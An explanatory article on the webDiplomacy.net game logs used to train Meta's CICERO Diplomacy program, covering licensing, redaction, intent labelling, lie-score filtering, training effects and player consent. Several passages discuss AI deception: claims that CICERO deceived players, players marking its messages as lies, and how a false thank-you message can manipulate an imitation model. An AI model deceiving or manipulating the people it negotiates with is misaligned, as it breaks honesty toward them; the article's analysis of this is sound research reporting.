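# The webDiplomacy.net game logs used to train Meta's CICERO

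## What are the game logs, and how did Meta get them?

webDiplomacy.net is a hobby website where people play the board game Diplomacy against each other over the internet. The site stores what happens in each game: the orders that players give to their pieces and, in games that allow conversation, the private messages they send while bargaining. In 2022 FAIR, the fundamental AI research group of the company Meta, used the logs of 125,261 such games to train CICERO, the first AI program to reach human-level play in Diplomacy while negotiating in everyday language. Those logs, the corpus for short, were CICERO's main source for how Diplomacy players talk to one another.

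### The game and the program

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. On a normal turn, each player writes one order for every army and fleet they own, telling it to hold its region, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All orders take effect simultaneously, and there are no dice or cards. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually gets it; if their support is equal, neither moves. Players can also support each other's units. For example, the order "A MAR S A PAR - BUR" means that the army in Marseille supports the army in Paris as it moves to Burgundy, and this is valid even if the first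 army is Italian and the second French. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that players often cannot make progress alone, so they have to make deals.

Players negotiate in private, two at a time, before they write their orders. Their agreements are not binding, and a player may promise the same help to two rivals and give it to neither. Hobbyists call this talk "press", so a full-press game allows private messages between players and a no-press game allows no messages. Most games end without an outright winner, and a scoring rule then divides the points. CICERO's games stopped at the end of the game-year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as many points as five.

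CICERO has two main parts. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, writes its messages. The planner predicts what the other players will order and chooses CICERO's own orders. It steers the dialogue model by giving it an intent, which is the set of orders that the sender and recipient of a message would most likely give if no more were said after it. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model will tend to ask for that support. Filters then remove messages that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or reveal too much. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) reports that FAIR entered CICERO anonymously in 40 games of a fast-paced league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. FAIR therefore tested CICERO in the same online community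 that had produced its training data. CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents; seven equal players would average 14.3%.

### Why FAIR needed human games

Programs such as AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play (playing against copies of themselves), without studying records of human games. In theory, for two-player games with strictly opposed interests, certain self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. A program using such a strategy doesn't need to account for its opponent's habits or expectations.

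That guarantee fails once players can gain by cooperating. A game like Diplomacy may have several stable but incompatible ways of playing, and self-play can settle on one that no human uses. Human players have conventions even in the silent version of the game. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who propose a draw by ordering units to convoy to Switzerland, and players who submit a deliberately impossible order as a hint to a third party. A program trained only by self-play would have no basis for interpreting those orders as people do.

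FAIR had seen this problem in its earlier work on Diplomacy without dialogue. Its researchers built a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but the same algorithm did poorly in games with several human players. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed this to a policy at odds with what potential human allies expected. Language makes the problem worse. They also cite earlier experiments in which programs trained by self-play succeeded at their tasks while their language became uninterpretable. If both sides of a conversation are copies of one program, any string of words can come to mean "support me into Burgundy", and the reward for winning doesn't favour the English meaning.

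Training a program with a wide range of artificial partners might get round this, if people resemble some of them. This has worked without human data in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game used in AI research. Brown and colleagues doubt that it can work for language, because there are far too many equally usable private languages for any sample of partners to cover. Meta made a related point about strategy in *CICERO* (2022), its announcement of 22 November, saying that a cooperative game requires a model of what people really do, not of ideal play by copies of the program.

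FAIR still used self-play, kept close to human patterns of play, to train the planner to estimate how good a position is. But simulating whole conversations in that process would have taken an extremely large amount of computation, so the self-play games contained no messages. FAIR depended on logs of human conversations for CICERO's dialogue.

### What the corpus contains

Bakhtin and colleagues report that the corpus has 125,261 games, of which 40,408 (32%) contain dialogue. Those games hold 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game on average. Seven players form 21 pairs, so that is an average of roughly 15 messages per pair over a whole game. The average player sent or received about 91 messages. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 per game in its league games, about three times as many.

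The other 84,853 games contained only moves. FAIR couldn't use them to teach a program to write messages, but did use them to train models of how people move. They were not necessarily all no-press games. Bakhtin and colleagues do not break them down, so some may be full-press games in which nobody wrote anything, or whose messages never reached Meta. The earlier dataset of Paquette and colleagues left out messages even though its full-press games outnumbered its no-press games by about three to one.

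Each log contains more than orders and text. Brown and colleagues list what they fed to the dialogue model, and the list gives a fair idea of the records:

- the position on the board and the orders of earlier turns
- the sender of each message and the time since the previous one
- the length of a turn, the scoring system, and whether the players were anonymous to each other
- votes for a draw, where the game made these available

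webDiplomacy removed the link between accounts and people, and redacted personal details in the messages, before it released the data. The accounts remained distinguishable from one another, however, and this let FAIR compute a skill rating for each from its results. One useful thing was missing. The site had not recorded when turns began and ended, so FAIR could only roughly estimate how much time a player had left when writing a message.

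Brown and colleagues call the corpus "uncurated" and suspect that this is why their model's messages varied so much in style and quality. They also say it contains only about 100,000 final game outcomes, about 25,000 fewer than the number of games. They do not explain the difference, which may be loose rounding or may mean that up to a fifth of the games had no usable ending.

Neither the *Science* paper nor its supplement gives the years the corpus covers or the criteria for selecting games. The earliest possible date is around the mid-2000s, when the site seems to have started, judging by its owner's description. The latest is 15 September 2022, when *Science* received the manuscript. "Uncurated" suggests that nobody picked out the good games, but the export may or may not have included unfinished games or games on unusual maps. Some players in the corpus may not have been human. FAIR's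 own no-press program had played 116 anonymous games on the site by October 2020, and without the corpus's dates there is no way to tell whether it includes those games.

### From Montreal to Meta's licence

webDiplomacy was sharing data with AI researchers before Meta published anything on the game. The first known partner was MILA, the machine-learning institute in Montreal. There Paquette and colleagues assembled 156,468 anonymized games and trained a program called DipNet to predict human orders from them. The set comprised 105,266 full-press games without their messages, 33,279 no-press games, 1,290 in which all messages were public, and 16,633 on non-standard maps. Other researchers could ask for the data through a webDiplomacy moderators' e-mail address, but they had to describe their purpose and sign a confidentiality agreement.

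Accounts of that dataset's origin differ slightly. In *No Press Diplomacy*, a master's thesis built around the article of the same name, Paquette (2019) writes that the dataset was compiled after "the signing of a partnership with an external site" and that the games came from that site. The thesis does not name it. But FAIR's researchers, who took up the data a year later, described the webDiplomacy games as only a subset of it. If they were right, the Montreal group had at least one other source.

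Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers on CICERO, began work on the project in 2019 and expected it to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. The first result to draw on the site's games was a program for no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained it on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy.net in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They also had anonymized player identifiers and knew whether each game was full-press or no-press, information they describe separately from the Montreal data. They thanked Kestas Kuliukas, the site's owner, and the webDiplomacy team for "providing the dataset".

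So FAIR had a working relationship with the site, and some of its data, by October 2020 at the latest. Its 2020 program did not use messages. Neither FAIR nor the site has published how the dataset grew from 46,148 games in 2020 to 125,261 in 2022, or when FAIR received the messages. Two more years of play would account for some of the growth, and a wider export of old games could account for the rest.

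On 17 November 2021 the site's owner, kestasjk (2021), announced on its forum in *Codazen & FAIR 3rd party dev work* that a firm called Codazen would rebuild parts of the website with funding from FAIR. The plans included point-and-click order entry, better support for phones, a more responsive chat window and more help for new players, including practice against AI opponents. The owner explained that the volunteers had too little time and that the site was stuck in a "mid-2000s state". FAIR, the owner wrote, wanted to support the players, promote Diplomacy as a setting for AI research and make the game more pleasant to play, particularly against bots. The post also mentions the site's earlier work with MILA. It does not mention licensing game logs, and the only licence it mentions is for the website's code, all of which was to be open source.

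Some weeks later, Meta recruited players on the forum for a month-long tournament against its latest no-press program, offering roughly $15 an hour through a contractor called Appen. One member complained in the thread *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* that Facebook was infiltrating the community. Someone, evidently the owner, replied that the arrangement was "a willing partnership" like the one with MILA.

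The licence appears in a single sentence at the end of the *Science* paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues state under data availability that the training data "was licensed from WebDiplomacy.net by Meta AI". In the acknowledgments, they thank K. Kuliukas for providing access to the data and supporting the research. The "K.K." credited with Diplomacy expertise and data annotation in the list of contributions is Karthik Konath, one of the paper's authors, and not Kuliukas, who isn't an author.

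That sentence shows that Meta had a licence from the site, but not whether Meta paid for it, since a licence can be free. No published source gives the licence's date, price or terms, and it is unclear whether it covered the data FAIR was already using in 2020. Brown and colleagues describe limits on who could see the messages but don't attribute those limits to the licence.

No source connects the Codazen work to the logs, though it may have been part of a deal for them. The same two parties were involved, and the site received something of value in the year before CICERO appeared. But FAIR had been using webDiplomacy games for at least a year before the owner announced the rebuilding. The work may instead have been, as the owner said, help for a site where FAIR wanted to continue its research.

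## How were the messages cleaned and labelled with intended moves?

Before releasing the messages, webDiplomacy redacted personal details that players had included. The logs also didn't link messages to the orders they were about, so FAIR trained a language model to guess the orders behind each message.

### Removing personal details

Language models can memorise pieces of their training text, and someone with the right prompt can sometimes extract them. Brown and colleagues cite such "training data extraction attacks" as a reason to protect the players' messages. If a player sent an ally an e-mail address, a model trained on that message might repeat the address to a stranger.

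webDiplomacy ran a program that replaced each personal detail in the messages with a marker. During CICERO's league games, the site redacted the messages it passed to CICERO in the same way. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on FAIR's team, describes "redacting anything that could be remotely personal". Stricter redaction protects players better but also deletes more harmless text. Kestas Kuliukas of webDiplomacy told Vice that the work was sometimes stressful because the site had to deliver batches of data on time and redact them properly while still handing over as much as possible.

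To check the program, people redacted 100 games by hand and compared the results. The program achieved 100% recall, meaning it removed every detail that the human checkers had removed. Recall doesn't count needless deletions, and Brown and colleagues give no figure for these. They could easily occur in a game full of place names like Paris and Warsaw.

One hundred games is also a small sample of the 40,408 with dialogue. If the program had missed something in 3% of those games, or about 1,200, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). So a clean result on 100 random games rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. The real rate may be far lower, or zero.

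It could also be higher, because Brown and colleagues don't explain how the 100 games were chosen, or whether the site kept adjusting the program until it passed on them. If it did, the program would probably do worse on other games. Human checkers also overlook things, so the program could miss a detail they missed and still score 100%.

FAIR added its own safeguards to CICERO's output. It blocked the dialogue model from producing the redaction markers, which the model would otherwise have copied from its training text. A filter also rejected messages that contained web addresses, e-mail addresses, common names or imitation redactions. This filter belonged to a group that rejected 14 messages from a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones, which the model had generated for positions in the first 15 league games. The group also rejected messages with formatting faults or imitations of the website's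 automatic notices, so the count doesn't show whether any of the 14 contained a real person's details.

Blocking the markers mostly keeps CICERO's messages tidy. The filter could stop a leaked e-mail address, but Brown and colleagues don't list phone numbers, unusual surnames or employers among its categories. These safeguards apply only to what CICERO sends, so if the dialogue model memorised something the redaction missed, it is still in the model.

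### Why the orders that players gave make poor labels

FAIR wanted the dialogue model to learn p(y | x, z), the probability of a message y given an intent z and the model's other inputs x, such as the conversation so far and the position on the board. During play, the planner supplies z to steer the dialogue model. Training the model this way required examples that paired each message with an intent, but the corpus had no such labels.

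Bakhtin and colleagues decided against labelling messages with the orders that both players gave at the end of the turn, which the logs record, because the sender may have been lying or later messages may have changed the sender's plans. Suppose a player writes "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacks. If FAIR used the actual orders, this offer of support would be labelled with an attack. After enough examples like this, the dialogue model would learn to rely less on the intended moves when writing messages. It might even learn to promise support when the planner had chosen an attack.

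FAIR also considered richer labels, which might have covered a message's tone, the moves of third parties or only some of the orders. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that these would have been harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to put the dialogue model in situations unlike its training data.

### How FAIR inferred the intended orders

FAIR trained a separate intent model to predict orders from conversation. It started with BART-large, a smaller language model than the one that generates CICERO's messages, and trained it to predict messages in the corpus. It then trained the model to predict what a player ordered at the end of the turn, given the conversation, the board and the earlier orders. The output is a line of text such as "A APU H; A VEN H; F ION TUN", which means Italy's armies in Apulia and Venice hold while its fleet in the Ionian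 Sea moves to Tunis.

During this training, the intent model learned from the real orders. To label a message, FAIR changed the conversation that the model saw:

1. It cut the conversation off right after the message, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the prediction.
2. It added two invented messages, one from each player to the other, both reading "I've entered those orders." This signalled that the two had agreed on whatever the message proposed.
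3. It recorded the orders that the model then predicted for the sender and the recipient as the message's intent. These orders ran up to and including the next turn on which units move.

The model's input included all of the sender's conversations up to that point when it predicted the sender's orders, but the only messages included for the recipient's orders were those between the two players, as though the recipient were coordinating with nobody else. The recipient's part of the label therefore approximates what the recipient would do if they went along with the sender, not what they would really do.

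Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the method with a conversation between England and France. England offers to use its North Sea fleet to support the French unit in Belgium. France declines because that unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead. The two players then give those orders.

If FAIR had labelled messages with the final orders, the label for England's opening question would have been support for a move to Holland, which England hadn't mentioned. The intent model was given the conversation only up to that question, followed by the invented agreement. It predicted that the French unit in Belgium would hold with support from the North Sea fleet, as England had offered. By England's last message that turn, the conversation included France's correction, so the label changed to support for the move from Belgium to Holland.

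FAIR used the finished labels to train the dialogue model, which improved its messages. It also used them to train another model, which predicts the orders a person would likely discuss next. CICERO uses that model during play to help choose proposals that a human might make.

### Finding the turns that probably contained lies

Cutting off the conversation deals with later changes of plan, but not with lies. If players in the training data often promised one thing and ordered another, the intent model would learn to give promises less weight, and its labels would match the messages less closely.

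FAIR had no record of which messages were lies, so it estimated how likely each turn was to provoke an accusation. It used a version of the dialogue model that it had trained without intents. From the corpus, this model had learned when players tend to send complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". Brown and colleagues define a turn's lie score as:

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

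Here, s_t is the state of the game on turn t, D_t is the dialogue on that turn, and s_{t+1} is the state at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see the orders. M is the set of complaints, and P_{i→j} is the probability that player i would send complaint m to player j. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the complaints for each pair of sender and recipient, and the highest total is the turn's lie score.

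As an invented example, suppose M contains two complaints, and the model assigns a 2% chance to Turkey sending Russia the first and a 1% chance to it sending the second. The total is 3%. If no other pair has a higher total, the turn's lie score is 0.03, whether or not Turkey actually sent either complaint.

FAIR removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which it called the "truthful" subset. The 5% is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy. A turn containing a lie may score low if the victim had no way of noticing the lie, or if it was about something other than orders. A turn might score high because an honest player changed plans at the last minute. Because the score depends only on the most suspicious pair, one obvious betrayal could remove a turn on which everyone else was honest.

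Brown and colleagues don't report testing the score against known lies. They do cite a dataset of 17,000 annotated Diplomacy messages that other researchers had used to develop a lie detector, so such a test may have been possible.

### How well the labels matched the messages

FAIR tested the labels themselves on 194 messages, for which team members wrote down the orders each message was about. For example, they labelled "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with A MUN - BUR. A prediction counted as correct if it contained the orders they had written down, even if it also contained other orders. The table gives the results from Brown and colleagues as FAIR added each part of the method, with approximate message counts calculated from their percentages.

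| Version of the intent model | Correct | Messages out of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% | 149 |
| Also trained first to predict messages | 87% | 169 |
| Also given the invented agreement | 93% | 180 |
| Also trained only on the truthful subset | 97% | 188 |

Training the model on dialogue first made the largest difference. The truthful subset added four percentage points, or about eight messages. Some of that gain could be luck because the test was so small.

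The labellers co-wrote the paper and knew what the test was for. Brown and colleagues don't explain how they selected the messages. If they favoured clear proposals, 97% may be too high for the whole corpus, where players are often vague and a message like "thanks" may not be about any orders.

The test measures whether the label matches the message's wording, not whether the sender was sincere. If a player falsely promised to move Munich to Burgundy, A MUN - BUR would still be the correct label.

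### Did CICERO learn only from honest messages?

Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model learned from every message in the corpus except 20,563, which they set aside for validation (checking the model on text it hasn't seen). That leaves 12,881,099 messages, with none removed as suspected lies. This is consistent with Goff's comment to Vice that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". The truthful subset was training data for the intent model, which CICERO doesn't use during play.

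The labels probably made those lies less harmful. Suppose a player promised to support France into Holland and then attacked France. If the intent model labelled the message with the promised support instead of the attack, the dialogue model was trained on the lie as an ordinary example of offering support when support is the plan. During play, the planner gave the dialogue model the orders it had currently chosen for CICERO, so CICERO's messages tended to match those orders.

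This wouldn't always have worked, because the intent model used all of the sender's conversations to predict the sender's orders. If England promised to support France but told Germany that it would attack France, the model might have predicted the attack. The dialogue model would then have trained on a friendly promise paired with a hostile plan. Brown and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

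Other writers have described the truthful subset as if it were CICERO's own training data. In *AI Deception*, a survey preprint later published in *Patterns* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) state that CICERO's creators "trained CICERO 'on a "truthful" subset of the dataset'". Bakhtin and colleagues do use the words in the inner quotation, but about the intent model. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and states that CICERO's developers "explicitly excluded deceptive training data". The mistake is easy to make because Brown and colleagues write that they removed the 5% of turns "from the dataset" without repeating which model they mean.

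Both works argue that CICERO deceived people despite its developers' efforts to make it honest. Correcting the mistake doesn't weaken that argument, because one of those efforts was more limited than the works describe.

The intent model labelled every message in the dialogue model's training data. People labelled much smaller sets, such as the 194 test messages, so Vice is wrong to describe the corpus as "diligently labeled by human hands".

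Meta is more careful in its own statements. Its announcement describes automatic labelling and doesn't mention a truthful subset. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, as writing that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", and that it sometimes changes those plans. In a Reddit Q&A, the team wrote as MetaAI_Official that CICERO may change its plans but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

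Bakhtin and colleagues also credit the planner's control over the dialogue for making CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". All of these statements are about whether CICERO's messages match its current plans, not whether it learned to write only from honest players.

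## What did the logs teach CICERO, and what did they fail to teach?

Once every message had an inferred intent, FAIR could train the dialogue model. The model picked up the vocabulary and manner of webDiplomacy players, along with habits that FAIR then had to suppress. Copying those players did not make the model good at Diplomacy, and CICERO's strength came mostly from its planner.

### Training the dialogue model

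FAIR started with R2C2, a language model that had learned general English from internet text, and trained it further on the messages in the corpus. For each message, the model received the board, past orders, game settings, the sender's conversations with all six other players up to that moment, the message's intent and the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5.

The model could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so FAIR had to cut some of this history in long games. The model then predicted the message one token at a time. Training adjusted it to minimise this quantity, summed over all the messages:

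$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, z, y_{<k})$$

Here, y_k is the k-th token of the message the player wrote, y_{<k} is the part before it, z is the intent, x is the rest of the input and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the player's words, regardless of whether the message is true or persuades anyone.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the training data with a made-up example in which Turkey writes to Austria. The message begins "i want you to support me into the ION". It is paired with an intent, a set of orders in which Turkey's fleet moves from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea with support from Austria's fleet in Greece. From millions of such pairs, the model learned to turn a set of orders into a request.

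The skill rating gave FAIR some control over which players the model imitated. FAIR sorted accounts into five groups of roughly equal size, with 5 for the strongest players. During play, FAIR always set the rating to 5 so that the model would write like stronger players.

CICERO's style was still uneven, most of all in the first message of a game, when there was no conversation to continue. FAIR therefore added two messages written by Diplomacy experts to the model's input, as though CICERO had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, evaluators preferred the message generated with this addition 73% of the time.

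FAIR trained several other models on the corpus. Some predicted players' orders, with or without the players' messages as input, and the planner used these predictions as a starting point. Another predicted when a player would send the next message. To filter out nonsense, FAIR trained sixteen classifiers to distinguish real messages from corrupted or badly generated ones.

Experts labelled 348 of the dialogue model's 1,448 messages from development games (24%) as nonsense. With the settings FAIR chose, the classifiers used to filter out nonsense caught 90% of these but rejected 63% of all the messages, so about two-thirds of what they rejected was sensible. In the league games, they rejected 53% of messages.

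### Did the board and the intents improve the messages?

FAIR compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. The first version saw only the conversation, the second also saw the board and other game information, and the third also received intents. Bakhtin and colleagues report these results for messages that had not yet gone through the filters:

| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
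|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Board state added | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Intents also added | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

The raters were two expert Diplomacy players who co-wrote the paper. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which model had written each one. They chose the 126 situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not hold for more routine moments in a game.

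Seeing the board improved factual accuracy the most, raising the number of messages that fitted the position from 78 to 106. Intents added only four more, but they raised the number that fitted CICERO's plan from 105 to 117, which was their main purpose. They also raised the number of high-quality messages from 37 to 47, though a gain of ten in a sample this small could be luck. "High quality" meant notably good by the standard of an average human player, so messages that weren't rated high quality could still be usable.

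FAIR measured perplexity in a separate test, using real messages held back from training. A perplexity of 7.70 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.7 equally likely tokens. Intents lowered perplexity partly because the intent model had read each message before labelling it, so the label contained clues to the words that the dialogue model had to predict. The lower perplexity shows that the dialogue model used its intents, but not that it understood players better.

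### Habits and gaps in the data

Players on webDiplomacy often chat about their lives, their time zones, earlier games and problems with the website. The dialogue model learned to do the same, but it had no personal life or earlier games to describe, so it invented details. FAIR blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

The corpus also contains many insults and hateful messages. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model rarely produced offensive text in a peaceful conversation, but hostile prompts could easily make it do so. Ordinary toxicity filters were no use because "Let's attack France" is a normal suggestion in the game. FAIR extended a public list of offensive words by searching the corpus for hostile language and by prompting the model with openings such as "He's such a..." to see which insults it produced. The resulting filter caught only three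 or four of about 1,300 unfiltered messages.

CICERO tended to call other players "he". In the training data, 75% of the pronouns FAIR counted were masculine and 1% were feminine. The rest were "they", "them" and "their", some of which must have referred to groups. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that CICERO might misgender players and advise later researchers to watch for this, but they don't describe a fix.

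Some of CICERO's faults came from gaps in the logs. Few messages contain numbers, and the model often miscounted armies or territories by one or two. Players also rarely tell the victim of a planned attack the truth about it, so when the planner chose a hostile move, the dialogue model could receive an intent unlike those in its training data.

Copying the average player would also have made CICERO too quiet. The top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. FAIR added rules that made CICERO try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game-years, and to contact a player whenever its plan involved cooperating with them.

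The timing model had no record of when turns began and ended, so it often scheduled messages too close to the deadline to get a reply, or even after the deadline. FAIR therefore used the model only to decide whether to write, and sent each message after 15 seconds or once CICERO had finished composing it, whichever was later.

### Mistaking a sign of agreement for its cause

A false claim in a message can also change the predictions of a model trained to imitate human orders, and more data of the same kind would probably not have fixed this weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which CICERO plays England, and such a model gives a 94% chance that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, writes "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives an 85% chance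 that the army will go to Belgium.

This is probably because players in the logs seldom thank each other for agreements they haven't made. A thank-you message is therefore good evidence of an agreement, and the agreement leads to the convoy. The model learned that the message and the move go together, but not why. An opponent can exploit this by thanking the model for an agreement that was never made.

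CICERO's planner corrects for this by also taking into account what each move is worth. It chooses the orders a that maximise u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a), where u(a) is CICERO's expected share of the points, from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the probability from the imitation model. Suppose Russia's message leaves Norway with a probability of 1%. Belgium, which is 85 times as likely, then has an advantage of 0.003 × ln(85), or about 0.013. CICERO would still send the army to Norway if that raised its expected share by more than 1.3 percentage points.

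The same confusion appeared in simulated games against "imitation agents", programs that chose their orders and intents by copying strong human players. CICERO scored 32.0% against six of them, and 50.4% when FAIR made it send about four times as many messages. The same change against six other CICEROs raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%. In human games, many friendly messages tend to accompany friendly moves, so the imitation agents cooperated with whoever wrote to them most.

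The content of CICERO's messages hardly affected how imitation agents played. When CICERO played against them without intents or filters, it did no worse, scoring 35.5%, because it sent more messages. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that games against such agents are a poor way to test dialogue.

### How far imitation could go

The imitation agent was also a weak player. Alone against six CICEROs, it scored 4.5%, less than a third of the 14.3% that equal players would average. It learned from the same human games as CICERO but had no planner to reject bad moves.

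Human games were also a poor source for learning to judge positions. CICERO's planner relies on a value function, which estimates each player's final score from the current position. FAIR normally trained this function by self-play. When FAIR trained it only on human games instead, CICERO's score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% against six imitation agents, and from 14.3% to 8.2% against six ordinary CICEROs.

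The corpus has relatively few final results, and a game's result is a very noisy indicator of who was ahead several game years earlier. Self-play can supply far more games, but FAIR's self-play still depended on the corpus because it penalised the program for straying too far from the moves people make.

A program trained this way can still find strategies that people overlook. Diplodocus, FAIR's program for no-press games, also combined self-play with human data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in one case it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets.

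### How CICERO communicated with people

CICERO's league results did not show how much of its success came from its messages rather than its moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two in 24 new games, each with two to four human players and CICERO in the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 of them. Copies of CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. CICERO also finished with more supply centres on average than people did when playing each of the seven powers.

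To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before any conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. Both made such attempts in about 8% of their messages.

CICERO seemed to keep its word more often than people did. The researchers' software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other, though only about half of these flags were correct. But players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

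Unlike the league players, these players knew that CICERO was in the game, and they became fairly good at recognising it. They reported lying in about 5% of their messages to CICERO and 2% of their messages to people. Some of CICERO's trouble with persuasion may therefore reflect distrust of a known bot rather than a failure to learn from the logs. CICERO's design probably contributed too, since it considered how a message would affect the current turn but not the longer relationship.

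Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which every player was a copy of CICERO. Three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies sending the most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be zero. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia. Talking more to CICERO has little effect on it, so this experiment can't show how much messages matter in games with people.

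FAIR's league data suggest that negotiating helped CICERO coordinate with other players somewhat. Bakhtin and colleagues compared CICERO's orders before and after each turn's negotiations. Conversation increased the number of supported moves it successfully coordinated from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players averaged 3.5.

### Can later programs do without the corpus?

Newer language models learn far more from general text than CICERO's did, and researchers have used them to play Diplomacy with little or no data from human games. The results for full-press games, in which players negotiate, are the most relevant to whether a program needs to train on the messages in the logs.

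*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-press program built around existing language models such as GPT-4. The program reasons about other players' intentions and stores experience from self-play, but it doesn't train on human games. In games with four Richelieus and three CICEROs, each Richelieu won 6.83% of the time and each CICERO 6.03%. With three Richelieus and four CICEROs, the rates were 6.70% and 6.10%. Margins this small could be luck, but Richelieu at least kept up with CICERO. GPT-4 without the added planning and memory won only 0.4% of its games against CICERO.

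*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models could finish full-press games without any Diplomacy training. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, though newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Better instructions made a large difference. Playing France against other language models, one small model won three of ten games with basic instructions and nine of ten with instructions that urged it to attack.

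A language model that can play a full game of Diplomacy may not negotiate as people do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had three language models write replies in 1,000 negotiations from the webDiplomacy corpus. The models used a different mix of tactics from the human players, with less reassurance and fewer personal opinions. Further training on 18,420 human messages narrowed the gap, although differences in those two tactics persisted. That is about one in every 700 messages in the corpus, so a small sample may be enough to make a modern model sound more like a webDiplomacy player. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the training would also help models win more games.

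*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports beating CICERO in no-press games with "only 1.5% of the data". Its program scored 23.0% against a mixture of opponents, while CICERO, with its planning search switched off, scored 20.8%. The 1.5% is an estimate based on computing power, not a share of the human logs. The program's training games came from DipNet, a Montreal program that had learned by imitating people, so DipLLM still depended indirectly on human games. Players in no-press games can't send messages, so the result cannot show whether a program needs human conversations to learn to negotiate.

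Together, the full-press results suggest that a program no longer needs millions of Diplomacy messages to discuss the game in English or compete with CICERO. But none of these four groups tested a program against human players, so their results can't show whether the newer models understand what people expect of an ally.

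## Did the players consent, and who may use the data?

The players whose messages were used to train CICERO had less say over the use of their conversations than the 82 people who played against it in the 2022 league. Meta told the league players about CICERO afterwards and asked permission before publishing their conversations. There is no public evidence that Meta or webDiplomacy asked the other players before CICERO was trained on their messages. Some people may belong to both groups, since FAIR tested CICERO on the site that supplied the data.

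### What could players in the corpus have known?

Bakhtin and colleagues report that the site licensed the data to them and that personal details were redacted, but they don't mention anyone asking individual players for consent. The site may still have asked. However, they describe how they sought consent from the league players, so they would probably have mentioned a similar request to the much larger group of players in the logs.

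webDiplomacy had been open about its interest in AI for years. In September 2019 zultar, in *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, announced the site's first machine-learning bots on behalf of its moderators. The lead developer added that "university partners" trained them, without explaining on what. Later replies, in *AI bots on webDiplomacy* (2020), filled this in: the bots had learned from thousands of human games, and "we are still gathering data". Anyone following the thread could have worked out that researchers were using the site's games. But these bots played without messages, so players had little reason to think about their private conversations.

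When kestasjk, the site's owner, announced Meta's funding in November 2021, members welcomed the news, one calling it "huge". In *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, a member answered the complaint about Facebook by calling its involvement "awesome" because it let them play an advanced bot. The owner argued that people could dislike Facebook and still accept the good things its affiliates did. Nobody in either thread objected to the use of private messages, but neither opening post had mentioned it.

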